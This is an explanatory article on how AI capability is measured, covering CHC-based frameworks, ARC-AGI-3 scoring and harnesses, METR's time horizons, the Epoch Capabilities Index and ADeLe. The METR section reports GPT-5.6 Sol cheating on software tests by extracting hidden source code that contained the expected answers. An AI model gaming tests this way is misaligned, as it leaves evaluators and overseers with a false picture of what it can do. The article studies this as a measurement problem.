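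Kearns argues that the main factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted one set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than an existing method based on a few abilities extracted from benchmark results. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) explained only 25% of the variation in their general factor, so size measured this way can't be the full explanation. However, the number of parameters leaves out how much data and computing power went into training.

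These results count against using the CHC categories for language models, but they don't rule them out. Ilić and Gignac had to use existing written tests that weren't designed to isolate CHC abilities. Such tests also leave out much of what the AGI Score covers, including hearing and long-term memory. And if every model in a sample scored zero for storing memories, that ability would correlate with nothing, so the analysis would not detect it. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a profile as uneven as GPT-5's.

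Another approach is to look inside the models. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) wrote separate test sets for ten abilities based on the CHC theory and used them to find the parameters that mattered most for each ability in three language models. The researchers then disabled those parameters to see which benchmark scores fell. The patterns were similar across the three models, which suggests that the categories correspond to something inside them. But the researchers chose the ten abilities in advance, so the results can't show that this list describes a model better than another would.

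### The case against human tests

The strongest criticism of these frameworks is that a human test score may not mean the same thing when a machine takes the test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that psychologists calibrate each test for a particular population, so anyone using it on another population should first check for measurement invariance. Without measurement invariance, equal scores needn't mean equal amounts of a trait.

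Their worked example is a personality test item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60² = 0.36). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

This example doesn't show that ability tests fail in the same way. Sühr and colleagues treated 100 runs of one model as 100 individuals, and much of the variation between runs may be random. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

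Sühr and colleagues' warning about professional exams is more relevant to capability. The bar exam doesn't test whether candidates make up court cases, because people who pass it know not to. GPT-4 passed the exam but scored zero for avoiding invented facts on the AGI Score. Sühr and colleagues mention that a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI.

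The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress because they rank models reliably. In one study, researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition tests with new pictures. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but reply that a stable ranking of models trained on the same data doesn't show how any of them compares with people on other tasks.

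The creators of the two frameworks accept part of the criticism, and Olawale Salaudeen co-authored both the AGI Score and the paper by Sühr and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they weight all ten abilities equally because tests like Raven's matrices predict people's performance on other mental tests but may not do so for AI. Even with equal weights, the total isn't neutral, because merging categories changes it. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their list of faculties, and say that researchers still need to establish how weakness in each faculty affects real work.

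The objection matters less for claims about whether a model can do a particular task. If a model can't repeat a phone number in a new session, it lacks that ability, whatever the test measures in humans. The objection matters much more for claims that a high score on Raven's matrices shows a general capacity to solve new problems, or that a system scoring 57% is more than halfway to AGI.

Researchers could test those broader claims directly by giving the same tests to many people and many models and comparing the loadings, but they would have trouble finding enough independent models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many are variants of a few originals. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Unlike psychologists, however, AI researchers can alter the test-taker. For example, they could give a model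 a working long-term memory and check whether its memory scores rise while its other scores stay the same.

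## Learning speed compared with human players in ARC-AGI-3

The AGI Score and DeepMind's cognitive framework mostly measure what a system can already do. In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency* instead, which is how much skill a system gains at new tasks from a given amount of knowledge and practice. Suppose two people get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, but one needed 200 hours of lessons and the other needed 500 despite already speaking Spanish. The first learned much more efficiently, and Chollet would count that efficiency as a better sign of intelligence than the exam mark.

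In outline, Chollet's formula is

efficiency = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over many tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has met before. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it has practised on. Chollet defined these quantities through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs for certain jobs, which nobody can calculate in general. As a practical substitute, Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

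The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs a series of such tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its third test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### The earlier puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires no schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another.

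Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It was one of the first models to reason at length before answering, so the jump coincided with a real change in what models could do. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, are harder and take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

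Some of this progress may have come from practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the ARC puzzles' colour code, matching 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or colours. A high score from such practice would reflect experience, which Chollet's formula is supposed to divide out.

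### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Players are not told the rules or the goal. The prompt tells AI models only that they are playing a game and should win it.

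Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys and flowers. ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private, and its official scores come only from private games. Practice on the public games could make scores on them meaningless. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

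ARC Prize tested the games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. They came for 90-minute sessions, played each game only once, and received $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they completed. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. In the data released with its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that the 100% figure for humans on ARC-AGI-2 had a similar basis.

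### From actions to a score

The score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level. If the baseline human took *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level score is

(h / a)².

An AI that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores (10/20)², or 25%. The plain ratio would give 50%, so squaring penalizes extra actions more heavily. The score also depends on which player sets the baseline. If that player had needed 15 actions, the same play by the AI would earn (15/20)², or 56%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median on a level, so any level it completes earns at least about 4%.

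ARC Prize changed the human baseline about three weeks after launch. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline was the second best of ten first-time players and that no level could earn more than 100%. In April, ARC Prize switched to the *upper median* because it had found a level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution. The upper median is the middle player, by number of actions, among those who finished the level. If an even number finished, it is whichever of the two middle players took more actions. On levels that only two or three people finished, the baseline is the same player under both definitions, so the change mainly affected the easier levels.

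The foundation also raised the cap on each level to 115%, because players who comfortably beat the baseline on all but one level still scored below 100%. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. At launch GPT-5.4 had 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, while in the April paper they have 0.20% and 0.50%. Looser rules can't lower a run's score, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, perhaps a new run.

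ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* still caps each level's score at 115%, which a system reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline player. The formula in the April paper would allow 132%, because it squares the ratio after capping it, but the accompanying text gives the cap as 115%. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing the first four of five levels earns at most 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

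Quite different play can therefore earn the same score. In a six-level game, a system scores 48% if it matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck, or if it finishes all six but takes 45% more actions than the baseline on each. A strong level can also make up for a weak one. In a five-level game, a system that scores 115% on each of the first four levels and 70% on the last still totals 100%, despite taking about 20% more actions than the baseline player on the last level. ARC Prize wrote in April that a total of 100% means a system matched or beat the median player on every level, but its scoring rules don't guarantee this.

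*momom2's Shortform* complains that the scoring guarantees high human scores, penalizes anything below them and doesn't distinguish between results above them, which makes it almost a yes-or-no test. Models have scored at many points between 0% and 100%, so it isn't that crude. But a system that takes three times as many actions as the baseline gets only 11%, so large improvements among weak systems barely show. The complaint about the top of the scale is correct, because a system that needs half the baseline's actions gets the same score as one that needs a tenth.

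The baseline is also higher than typical human performance, because it excludes people who never finished a level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Results in 2026

Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from move to move. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra typically worked out a game's mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and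 planning moves.

Other companies caught up within weeks. The table combines official scores from ARC Prize with standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month | Standard harness (%) | Highest official score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
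| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

Smaller models score far lower. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the grid puzzles in the first two doesn't necessarily carry over to the games in the third. ARC Prize also holds a competition for purpose-built systems. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%, and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

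### The model or the model with its memory

At launch, ARC Prize tested models without a special harness, reasoning that an AGI shouldn't need outside help with a new task. It also had evidence that results obtained with a harness could be misleading. Researchers at Duke University had built one for a few public games, which let a model write code to search its past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

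However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a serious drawback of the official setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also removed the oldest moves. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarized old material when space ran out, which it calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

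Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if a company offers them to all its customers, but not harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledges a "potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but finds it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

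ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead when each model's best score is compared.

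*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) criticizes news reports, including some from the outlet that published it, that compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement over Sol's score, so the title overstates the case. But the harness matters a great deal. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

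The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people. Human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next, and the adapter gives the model no advice about the games. Making a model rely on its notes is a bit like replacing a human player after every move with someone who has read only what the last player wrote down. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing how well different models cope with the same restricted interface. Live Science reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon also used a provider adapter to score 97.5%.

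### What the action count leaves out

Learning a game takes time, computation and data, and often involves some risk. ARC Prize counts only actions, partly because they are comparable between a person and a machine. Blind trial and error uses many actions, and outside a game each one could break something or hurt someone. Thinking isn't counted, so a person may think for as long as the session allows, and a model may examine thousands of possible moves before making one.

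In its 99.9% run, Astra needed about half as many actions as human testers but cost about 17 times as much per game. The run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers got through about nine games per session, so ARC Prize paid them around $20 per game, including the bonus for completing it. More thinking doesn't always cost more. With the Standard harness, Astra's run cost $26,098 at maximum effort and $48,090 at medium effort, because better planning at maximum effort meant fewer moves and fewer requests to the model.

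Leaving out prior training is harder to justify, because Chollet's formula divides by it. Two systems that each finish a level in 20 actions get the same score, even if one has practised on a million similar games and the other on none. People also have priors, including an evolved sense of how objects behave and, often, years of playing video games. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage of practice by keeping most games private and making them differ from the public ones. This makes it hard to memorize solutions, but a company could still train a model on invented games of the same kind, and ARC Prize can't inspect the company's training data. The test therefore measures how quickly an already trained system adapts to a new game, which is narrower than skill-acquisition efficiency in Chollet's sense.

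### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

When Astra's results prompted claims that AGI had arrived, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, disagreed, writing that mastering the benchmark was never meant to be "proof of achieving AGI". According to Live Science, the foundation's reason is that its puzzles are closed and deterministic, so they lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. In a given state of a game, the same move always has the same effect, and somebody has already decided what counts as winning.

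Some of the earlier publicity sounded bolder. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as an alarm for AGI. ARC Prize's April article on human performance began by stating that AGI is here when a system can learn like a human. But at launch, according to The Decoder, Chollet argued that a true AGI would eventually solve these games because ordinary people can. This implies that a system that can't learn the games isn't AGI, but not that a system that can learn them is, because the foundation's definition of AGI covers *any* skill a human can acquire. The same GPT-6 failed in nearly every trial of the HandsOn dexterity tests.

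Low scores were also hard to interpret. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, it had already, according to OpenAI, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Part of that low score was due to the harness, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings the model got only 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra's later jump in score did not carry over to every other test. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Live Science reports that Astra fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks.

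ARC Prize connects the games to this year's AI proofs in mathematics because both require finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The link is plausible, but it is based on a resemblance between the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol could do the mathematics long before it could play the games efficiently.

The foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas rather than apply known ones. That may require a different human baseline, since few members of the public could invent something new in the 20 minutes that ARC-AGI-3 allowed per game.

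## Human working time as a unit in METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, compares them with people using human working time, whereas ARC Prize counts moves. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with METR's chart of these horizons. Although hours form a ratio scale, a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

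### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest set consists of 66 single steps that take a programmer seconds, and the hardest, RE-Bench, contains research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours. The method has four steps:

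1. Skilled people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so two successes in two and eight hours make a four-hour task (√(2 × 8) = 4).
2. The AI model attempts each task several times, currently six, using a harness that gives it tools.
3. METR fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
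4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it passes through 80%.

If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's 50% horizon and *β* the slope of the curve, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t))).

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of task length counts as an equal step. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would have about a 23% chance of success on a four-hour task, which is two doublings above the horizon (1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23). It would have an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, on a task of about 12 minutes, which is 2.3 doublings below the horizon (ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3). It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 18 seconds or less.

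A flatter slope puts the 50% and 80% horizons further apart. When METR first tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low success rate for software that people have to rely on. METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated results page, that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

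The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

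### Results since 2025

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

The first four rows of the table come from that revision. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

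| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

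The new tasks changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 days, although the two estimates use mostly the same models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Testers need tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, about four hours, is still well within the range these tasks can measure.

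The time horizon also depends on how cheating is counted. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

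METR's latest statement dates from November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

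### How the human testers affect the number

METR's testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and drawn from METR's own peers. A different sample of testers could change every model's measured horizon.

Timing only successful attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose ten programmers try a task, three finish in 4, 8 and 16 hours, and seven give up. METR would record the task as taking eight hours, although the typical programmer in the group needs longer or can't do it at all. An AI that completes the task would get credit for only eight hours.

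The testers start without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they need longer than someone who works on it every day. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. A task that takes an outsider eight hours might take an insider less than one. Pay can also affect completion times, since testers with little to gain from finishing may work slowly or give up early. METR asks them to be quick but has acknowledged that their incentives were weak.

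If every recorded time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that multiplies all task times by the same factor therefore doesn't affect the trend, but one that is proportionally larger for longer tasks does. If estimators guess 20 hours for tasks that would take 10, but get the one-hour tasks right, recent models will seem to have improved faster than they did. METR can do little to rule this out while most of the long tasks have no measured human time.

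### Holding people to the same success rate

Human testers also fail more often on longer tasks. If we fit the same kind of curve to METR's data on people, their success rate falls to 50% at about 98 minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original test was 137 minutes, so by this standard it had already overtaken the people whose working times define the scale.

One argument that METR's metric understates AI relies on the decline in human success rates on longer tasks. If that decline continued, people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, so an AI would have to be far better than the human testers to reach the 50% success rate that a month-long horizon requires. The proposed alternative is the task length beyond which people are more reliable than the model. For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 hours, nearly twice its official horizon. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months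 rather than every seven.

A 50% success rate is not the same as human level, but using the point where a model's success curve crosses the human one is unreliable when the curves are nearly parallel, because a tiny change in either moves the crossing point a long way. Claude Opus 4.5's curve crosses the human one at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. On the human curve, people complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-paid testers completed 50%, the crossing point would drop to 36 minutes. METR would need to test well-motivated people on long tasks before anyone could take either figure seriously.

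### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the missing vertical axis

Epoch AI, a research group, summarizes AI progress in a different unit. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 50 benchmarks into one number per model. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is two units above its difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions. GPT-5 was once at 2.7 on the index and, after a rescaling, at 150.

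Epoch AI's index (ECI) has risen almost in a straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially, but both describe largely the same progress. The logarithm of the horizon has the same role in METR's formula as C has in Epoch AI's, so equal steps on the index correspond to equal *multiples* of time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. If four models released a year apart score 140, 145, 150 and 155, and the first has an 80% horizon of one hour, this rule gives the others horizons of two, four and eight hours. The index rises by five points each year, while the yearly gain in the horizon grows from one hour to four.

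Lewis argues that neither picture is correct, because AI capability has no good vertical axis. To say that one advance was larger than another, we need an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts of capability. Treating hours as such a scale has odd consequences. METR's later figures put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months afterwards, at 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

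Taking logarithms removes that result. Lewis's reason for taking them is that the time people need may grow exponentially with a problem's difficulty relative to their ability. An adult recalls a multiplication fact in a second but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Few would say that someone who can answer the exam question is a million times better at mathematics than someone who can only recall the multiplication fact. If human times grow in this way, the exponential curve partly reflects how people's working time increases with difficulty.

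But the straight line on the index doesn't settle the matter either, because Epoch AI's equal steps come from the assumed shape of the curve. Other shapes can fit the scores about as well while giving different steps, and without an assumed shape, the data support little more than a ranking. Even a perfect scale of success on benchmark questions might not rise evenly with the ability to do useful work. Lewis compares this to early thermometry, when the spacing of degrees differed slightly between mercury and alcohol thermometers. Physicists eventually used theory to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on the liquid, but nobody has a comparable theory of capability.

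### Claims that AI is accelerating

An exponential curve in hours keeps getting steeper even at a constant growth rate, so steepening alone can't show that AI progress is speeding up. On a logarithmic axis the same curve is a straight line, and researchers usually look for a bend in that line or in the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found such a speed-up on three of the four metrics it examined. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark on which models have no external tools. The other three lean towards programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on answers that a computer checks automatically.

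Lewis suspects that part of the bend around 2024 comes from the tests. Many new reasoning benchmarks came out at about that time, and they separate models more sharply than the older ones. METR's test has a similar transition from very short tasks to longer ones. A long task resembles a chain of short steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten in a row 35% of the time; at 95% per step, it does so 60% of the time. The same improvement therefore looks larger on long tasks than on short ones. Horizons and the ECI may both bend around 2024 because they share a distortion, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the bend is real.

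However, a distorted scale would be unlikely to explain several companies at different levels of capability all speeding up in the same month. Stretching a scale changes how large a step looks at a certain level of capability, whatever the date.

The most influential claim of acceleration comes from a METR report of November 5, 2026, which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but called this figure very uncertain. It also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have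 been unusually slow.

Some readers took the finding as a sign that superintelligence could be near. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important data.

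Lewis's objection applies here even if every number is correct. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year, which is twice as much capability per year only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the index. The same change would look much larger in hours. By Naam's rule of thumb, a model line that gains 10 points a year quadruples its horizon annually, and one that gains 20 points multiplies it by 16. A claim that a company reached a named level on a certain date, such as solving a fixed set of problems that its previous model couldn't, doesn't depend on how the points are spaced. Anyone with access to the model and the problems can test it.

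### Why hours are still useful

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the problem that METR's unit solved. Models tend to master a benchmark soon after it comes out, and scores on its replacement can't be compared with the old ones. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured tasks by how long they take people, which put tasks ranging from a few seconds to eight hours on one scale and let it compare models released six years apart.

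Unlike ECI points, hours are also used outside the test. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and managers estimate how long a project will take. Lewis grants that a reasonable first guess is that doing tasks twice as long means being twice as productive. That guess has not held up well so far. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's experiments found, with many caveats, that AI tools changed programmers' productivity by between −20% and +20%.

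Because people understand the unit, they can also check it against real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives AI agents' success rates on the company's own research tasks, grouped by estimated human time. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% in launching them.

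If we draw METR's curve through the middle of those two groups, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These 80% figures are rough extrapolations, since neither group includes tasks that short, but Naam gets a similar 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long.

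Part of that gap may come from whose working time is measured, since an experienced employee needs less time than the outsiders METR uses. Another part comes from METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. As Witkin notes, they also rarely penalize mistakes or require working with anyone else. A horizon in hours is therefore a reasonable guide to self-contained programming work, but a manager who used it to plan a research project would expect far too much of the AI.

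In July 2026 METR proposed money as another unit. Its *expenditure horizon*, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Above its horizon, each model achieved less than people did for the same money. The human cost includes failed attempts, which METR's time horizon leaves out. Two leading contributors said in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

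## Difficulty scales set by the world population

METR rates tasks only by how long they take people. ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels) rates each test question on 18 properties, including time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a few weeks before METR published its time horizon. In 2026 Romero and colleagues proposed tying ADeLe's levels to the world's population, so that a level would mean, for example, that one person in a thousand could answer the question.

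### How ADeLe works

ADeLe has a rubric, or written scoring guide, for each property. Levels run from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above, with three sample questions for each level. Eleven rubrics cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and its *volume*, which depends on how long a competent person needs to complete it. Ten easy sums marked as one question, for example, have a high volume. Both features make a question harder without requiring more ability.

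A question usually has very different levels on different rubrics. In a well-known psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each one on all 18 rubrics. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per rubric, with three people rating each question, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

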